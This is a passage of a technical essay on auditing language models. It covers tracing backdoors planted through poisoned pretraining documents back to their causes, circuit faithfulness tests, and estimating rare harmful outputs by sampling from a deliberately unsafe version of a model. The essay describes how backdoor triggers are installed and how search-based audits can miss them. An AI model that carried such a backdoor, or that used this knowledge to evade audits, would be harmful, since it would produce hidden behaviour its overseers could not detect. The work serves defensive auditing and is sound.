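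For data attribution, planting the documents during pretraining is probably the most realistic option. This doesn't always require training a model from scratch. Souly and colleagues also resumed training Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. They installed a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean data. How quickly the backdoor weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, so an evaluator comparing sets of planted documents should use the same amount of clean training after each.

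### Tuning and cost

Developers can tune their methods to examples they know were planted, and results from Yu and colleagues show how much changes to a method can affect recall. They improved several gradient-based methods by changing the loss and by averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. The new loss, the negative log-odds, keeps gradients from becoming tiny on tokens the model predicts confidently. In one test with distractors, the new loss raised the recall of simple gradient products from 1% to 35%, and adding the token rule raised it to 100%.

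In a removal test on a different set of facts, the new loss still helped, raising the drop in accuracy for TRAK from 8% to 40%. But the token rule changed the drop by at most six points in either direction. An evaluator who had only the original benchmark would have overestimated how much the token rule helps.

The best way to stop developers from tuning their methods to the test is to keep some planted causes secret, with different triggers and behaviours, until they have fixed their settings. Simple baselines also help, because a test that a keyword search can pass is too easy to show that attribution works. BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model, did well throughout the invented-fact tests because the documents and queries shared distinctive words.

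A more serious objection is the amount of compute required. Suppose an evaluator tests six methods at two deletion budgets, with five retrained models for each. That takes 60 training runs, plus ten for random deletion, five with all the plants deleted and five with nothing deleted, for a total of 80. This is far fewer than the 500 that Park and colleagues used for LDS on one dataset, although the stratified subsets would add more. Scoring also takes a lot of compute. In the main comparison by Yu and colleagues, attribution alone took about 2,400 GPU-hours.

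She can save runs by testing several plants in the same model. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) does something similar for image generators. It deletes the 2% of training data ranked highest for each of 20 generated images, retrains once without any of it, and repeats this six times. That removes up to 40% of the data, enough to change the model in other ways. The problem is much smaller with rare causes, because deleting the top 500 documents for each of five plants removes at most 0.25% of a million documents.

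Training a 13-billion-parameter model from scratch even 80 times is infeasible. The evaluator would have to test on smaller models or resume from checkpoints, and assume that the attribution methods rank in the same order at full size. The number of poisoned examples needed to install the gibberish backdoor hardly changed with model size, but the methods for tracing the backdoor to those examples may not scale in the same way.

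## Can worst-case search or rare-event estimation take the place of averages?

Worst-case search and rare-event estimation can only partly replace averages. An auditor can use worst-case search to find a small set of training examples that controls a behaviour, and prove that it does by deleting the set and retraining. Rare-event estimation can measure how often a behaviour occurs when ordinary sampling would probably never show it. But a search that finds nothing proves very little, and an estimated probability can change more than fiftyfold with the choice of prompts.

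### What random trials can rule out

If each trial fails with probability $p$, then $N$ independent trials all succeed with probability $(1-p)^N$. An evaluator who sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any $p$ that makes this probability smaller than 5%. Her upper bound is therefore

$$p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac3N .$$

Suppose an attribution method fails on a retrained model when its prediction for that model is badly wrong. LDS evaluations typically use 50 to 500 retrained models. With no failures in 50 models, the true failure rate could still be 6%, and with none in 500 it could still be 0.6%. Park and colleagues trained their 500 models on only 100 subsets, so for failures that depend on which examples are missing, the bound is 3% rather than 0.6%.

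The bound also holds only for the distribution the evaluator sampled from. In the earlier example, a random half of the data almost never omits all 100 poisons, so a method could be completely wrong about the effect of removing them all and still pass millions of random trials.

The same reasoning applies to the size of an error. With 95% confidence, the largest error in 59 independent trials is at least as large as 95% of the errors the distribution would produce. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used such calculations to work out how many inputs to test.

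### Looking at the worst inputs

They were testing circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that, according to the researchers who identified it, performs one particular task. To test a circuit on an input $x$, they ran the network on $x$ but replaced the signals from everything outside the circuit with signals recorded on another input. They then compared the circuit's next-token probabilities, $C$, with the full model's, $M$, using the KL divergence:

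$$D(M\,\|\,C)=\sum_t M(t)\log\frac{M(t)}{C(t)} .$$

This is zero if the two agree exactly, and large if the circuit gives little probability to tokens that the full model makes likely.

The three circuits came from earlier papers. One names the recipient of a gift, as in the GPT-2 example with Mary and John. Another completes sentences of the form "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" with a later year. The third gives the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function. For each task, the researchers paired each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 replacement inputs, making a million pairs.

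| Circuit | Mean divergence | Median | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient of a gift | 5.15 | 5.12 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 2.07 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Next parameter | 3.91 | 3.66 | 8.03 | 12.07 |

The averages are already poor. If the figures use natural logarithms, a divergence of 5.15 means the model's likely tokens are typically about 170 times less probable under the circuit. The scores are this bad partly because the test was harsher than the original ones. In the gift task, for example, the replacement input could differ in the place and the object as well as the names.

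The worst pairs were still informative because some had features in common. In the gift task, they often involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that other parts of the network become active in romantic contexts. In the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one replacement input, which had a parameter called `file`, and the circuit tended to output "file". The circuit for years did much better, and its top answer matched the model's even on its ten worst pairs.

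Despite its title, the paper tests a large random sample and does not search for inputs that make the circuit fail. The million pairs reuse the same 1,000 inputs, so up to about 0.3% of inputs could be worse than any the researchers saw. The gift sentences also used only eight objects. The test could not have triggered a backdoor that needs a phrase outside the templates.

### Model errors and formal guarantees

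Instead of averaging over all inputs, auditors can score a circuit separately on those the model gets wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues did this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) for several circuits, including four for the gift task. With one common form of ablation, those four agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. An average can easily hide this gap. In one test set of 26,000 prompts the model made 225 errors, so a circuit that disagreed with the model on all of them would lose less than one percentage point of overall agreement.

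Errors tend to be close calls that a small disturbance can flip, which explained much of the gap in some other tasks. In the gift task, a gap remained when the researchers compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. They then examined the inputs the model got wrong to find what the best-known circuit lacked. Adding 63 combinations of an attention head and a position in the sentence raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 points.

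Averages can also mislead when researchers choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that faithfulness, the usual measure of how well a circuit reproduces the model, is sometimes higher for the worse of two equal-sized circuits from the same search method.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace sampling with proof. They require the circuit's output $f_C$ to stay close to the full network's output $f_G$ on every input $z$ near a given image $x$:

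$$\|f_C(z)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{whenever}\quad\|z-x\|\le\varepsilon .$$

To check this, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. A verification program then bounds the difference between the two outputs over the whole region. The circuits that passed were much more robust than circuits chosen by sampling, which could fail after tiny changes to the image.

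This guarantee covers inputs that nobody would think to sample, but only near the chosen images. A blue square changes a few pixels greatly, so an image with that trigger would normally lie outside the covered region. The experiments also used only vision models, of the kinds that verification researchers commonly study. *Certified Circuits* (2026) deals with a separate problem. The search can return a different circuit when researchers swap the examples that define a concept.

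### The most influential small subset

A worst-case search over training data looks for the $k$ examples whose deletion would change the behaviour most:

$$S^*=\arg\max_{|S|\le k}\ \big[\phi(\hat\theta_{-S})-\phi(\hat\theta)\big].$$

Here $\phi$ is the output function, $\hat\theta$ are the trained parameters, and $\hat\theta_{-S}$ are the parameters after retraining without the set $S$. For the gibberish backdoor, $\phi$ could be the loss on the gibberish that follows the trigger phrase. With $k=250$, the answer should be the poisoned documents, or enough of them to break the backdoor.

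Checking every possible set is impractical. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 examples from 100, and checking them all would take 200 days at a microsecond each. The usual shortcut is to estimate each example's influence separately and take the $k$ highest. This relies on the same additive assumption as LDS, and *Most Influential Subset Selection* proves that the shortcut can fail in ordinary linear regression even if every individual influence is estimated exactly.

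One reason is amplification. Suppose a regression has $c$ copies of the same data point, each with leverage $h$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a point pulls the fitted line towards itself. Deleting all the copies then has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of deleting one. For ten copies with a leverage of 0.09, the ratio is 91. Each copy looks unimportant because the other nine hold the line in place. The opposite problem is cancellation, where deleting two influential points together changes the prediction less than deleting one of them.

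Recalculating the scores after each deletion helps with cancellation. It also beat the one-pass shortcut on every dataset in the paper's experiments, including one with a small neural network. But deleting 250 documents one at a time, with five retrained models at each step, would take 1,250 training runs.

For regressions with a single coefficient of interest, *Finding Most Influential Sets* gives a fast algorithm that always finds the best set. It uses the fact that deleting $S$ changes the coefficient by

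$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S}w_i}{T-\sum_{i\in S}c_i},$$

where $w_i$ measures how far point $i$ pulls the coefficient, $c_i$ is the point's contribution to the spread of the input variable, and $T$ is the total spread. The algorithm starts with a guess $\eta$ for the best possible ratio and selects the $k$ points with the largest $w_i+\eta c_i$. It then uses that set's actual ratio as the next guess, and stops when the selection no longer changes.

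Suppose $T=12$, point A has $w=3$ and $c=1$, and two identical points, B and B′, each have $w=2$ and $c=4$. All the other points have negative $w$ and small $c$. Deleting A alone changes the coefficient by 3/11, or 0.27, and deleting B alone changes it by 2/8, or 0.25. The algorithm searches for the best pair, starting from $\eta=0$. It first selects A and either B or B′, which changes the coefficient by 5/7, or 0.71. With $\eta=0.71$, A scores 3.7 and B and B′ score 4.9 each, so the algorithm switches to B and B′. Deleting both changes the coefficient by 4/4, or 1, and the next round selects them again. A search that deleted A first and never restored it would not find this pair.

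The algorithm took less than 0.2 seconds to find the most influential 100,000 points out of a million. The researchers also applied it to seven microcredit trials, each with at least 961 observations. Deleting one observation reverses the sign of the estimated effect in two of the trials, and deleting 15 is enough to reverse it in all seven.

Neural networks have no comparable exact method, so an auditor has to rely on approximate searches. If the behaviour disappears when she deletes the suggested set and retrains, she has found a set that matters. If the search fails, a decisive set may still exist, because its members can mask each other's influence. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports the same limit for leaderboards. Its approximate search found two votes on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' preferences,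 whose deletion changes the ranking. But when the search finds no such votes, it cannot show that a leaderboard is robust.

An influential set is not necessarily malicious. In their datamodel experiments, Ilyas and colleagues found small decisive sets for many ordinary photographs, so an auditor still has to read the documents she finds.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate the probability of an event that is too rare to sample directly. Instead of drawing from the real distribution $p$, the evaluator draws from another distribution $q$ in which the event is common, and then corrects for the difference:

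$$P=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right]\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h(x)$ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often three very small language models would choose a particular next token when given random inputs. The true probabilities, which they measured with 4.3 billion samples, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

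Importance sampling, which used gradients to find inputs that favoured the token, gave the best estimates. A second approach fitted a distribution to the model's activations or logits on ordinary inputs and extrapolated it to rare outputs. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

Wu and Hilton still value the second approach because importance sampling has to find an input that produces the output. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but estimating the hash's probability is easy by treating the outputs as random. A backdoor with a long secret trigger could be just as hard to find by search.

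### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling on full replies to estimate how often a model's reply to a fixed prompt will be harmful. For $q$, they use a deliberately unsafe version of the same model, made by pushing its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful replies. To keep $q$ close to $p$, they can blend the two versions' probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens.

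Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply to some prompt once in 10,000 times. An auditor who samples 500 replies has a 95% chance of seeing nothing harmful, and could then conclude only that the rate is below 0.6%. Now suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful reply half the time, and that each harmful reply is 5,000 times more probable under it than under the original. Each then has a weight of 1/5,000. If 250 of 500 replies are harmful, the estimate is

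$$\frac{250}{500}\times\frac1{5000}=0.0001,$$

with a standard error of about 4.5% of that value. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million replies to be as precise.

Real weights vary from reply to reply, so the savings are smaller. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could check this only for fairly common events, because they compared against 10,000 ordinary replies per prompt. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, far too low for 10,000 replies to confirm.

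A low estimate can also be wrong without any visible sign. Suppose the original model also has a backdoor that causes a different kind of harmful reply nine times in 10,000, and the unsafe version produces that kind only once in 100,000. A sample of 500 replies from the unsafe version would have a 99.5% chance of containing none of that kind, and the estimate would then be about one in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. This could happen because making a model more harmful in general may do little to bring out behaviour that depends on a particular trigger.

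Judging a model by one reply per request can be misleading. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. Rewording a request also changed the results. For one request to Phi-4, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%.

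Angell and colleagues also used these estimates to forecast the worst prompt in a larger set. If a share $F(\tau)$ of prompts have a risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. For example, if one prompt in 1,000 exceeds $\tau$, a set of 5,000 almost certainly contains one that does. The forecasts worked well on held-out prompts, but the test was easy because the researchers had randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, so nearly every request had rewordings in both parts of the split. The formula also assumes that the new prompts come from the same distribution, and an attacker can choose prompts that don't.

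### Searching for rare prompts in stages

RARETRAP, which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, varies the prompt instead of the reply and needs no access to the model's internals. It uses a smaller language model's vocabulary to define a distribution over 40-token prompts, and scores each reply by how extreme it is. The experiments studied replies that were extremely long or repeated themselves endlessly.

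The method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the most extreme replies. It varies those to produce 900 more prompts, accepting only changes that keep the reply at least as extreme as the new cut-off, and repeats the process with a higher one. Each stage covers about a tenth of the probability of the stage before. If $n$ of the 1,000 prompts reach the target after $s$ stages, the estimate is

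$$\hat P=0.1^{\,s}\times\frac{n}{1000}.$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, since superseded, the cut-offs rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. After three stages, about a third of the prompts produced replies of at least 20,000 tokens, giving an estimated overall probability of 0.0335%. The whole run used 3,700 prompts, with which ordinary sampling would be expected to find only one such reply. In four cases with more common events, the average estimates agreed with ordinary sampling.

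The probabilities depend heavily on which model supplies the vocabulary. One Nemotron model produced overlong replies to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to only 0.93% of prompts built from the vocabulary of a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the figures as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

The search also needs intermediate prompts that lead towards the rare behaviour. A prompt that produces a reply of 2,000 tokens may be close to one that produces 20,000. The gibberish backdoor may have no such intermediate prompts, since phrases resembling the trigger did not activate it. A staged search would then favour ordinary prompts that make the text slightly less predictable, and could miss the trigger entirely.

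### From a rare event to its cause

These methods estimate how often a behaviour occurs but don't identify which documents or components caused it. Two models could produce harmful replies at the same rate, one because of 250 poisoned documents and the other because of patterns learned from millions of ordinary ones.

These methods can, however, supply the query that attribution needs. RARETRAP keeps the prompts that produced the most extreme replies, and an auditor could trace each prompt and reply to the training data. If the behaviour has a trigger, she could also use the prompts to guess what it is, build matched pairs with and without it, and look for the responsible components with a method such as COAR.

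Importance sampling could even supply a better output function than any single reply. If $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability of a reply under the original model with parameters $\theta$, the gradient of the overall rate of harmful replies is

$$\nabla_\theta P=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p_\theta(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\right].$$

She could use this in place of the query's gradient in an influence function, which would then score each document by its effect on the rate itself. Without the weights, the scores would partly reflect replies that the unsafe version produces but the audited model almost never does. None of the three papers on rare events tested attribution this way.

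### Variation between training runs

Training is random too, so a behaviour can appear in one run and not in the next. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* tries to predict how deleting an example would change the distribution of outputs over training runs. It can compare the distributions with and without the example by their means, their variances, or the Wasserstein distance between them, which measures how far probability must move to turn one into the other.

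Suppose that when a certain group of documents is in the training data, the margin for the attacker's answer is +10 in half the runs and −10 in the rest, and that without the group it is always 0. The mean is 0 either way, so a method that predicts only the mean assigns the group zero influence, even though the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 10. Something like this could happen if the group has barely enough poisoned documents to install a backdoor. The usual five runs per subset are also too few to establish that a behaviour is rare. If none of the five shows it, its true rate could still be as high as 45%.

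To avoid retraining, the method estimates how each trained model's parameters would shift if one example counted for less. The shifted models approximate a sample from the distribution that retraining would produce. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on training, this shift converges to the one given by influence functions, apart from changes that don't affect the training loss to second order. In a test with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the shifted models' outputs were closer to those of retrained models than the original models' outputs were.

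But a small shift is unlikely to turn a model with a backdoor into one without it. Removing a whole group of poisons could lead training to a very different solution, and this is the case an auditor cares about most. Like LDS, the method also concerns training runs in general, not the specific model the auditor is examining.

### Cost and the choice of distribution

Rare-event estimation takes far less compute than retraining. An auditor can sample a few thousand replies even from a large commercial model, and she can use the training runs she saves for removal tests. Importance sampling requires access to the probabilities of both versions' replies and, as Angell and colleagues use it, to the model's weights. Formal verification gives the strongest guarantee, but only for small regions of input.

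Real users send prompts with some frequency, so an auditor can usefully estimate how often they will get a harmful reply, though an attacker will not sample prompts at random. Nobody trains a commercial model on a random half of its corpus, so the probability that a random subset omits every poisoned example describes only the evaluation. Estimating that probability more precisely would not help the auditor. For training data, she is better off searching directly for a decisive set of examples, and using planted causes to measure how often such a search fails.
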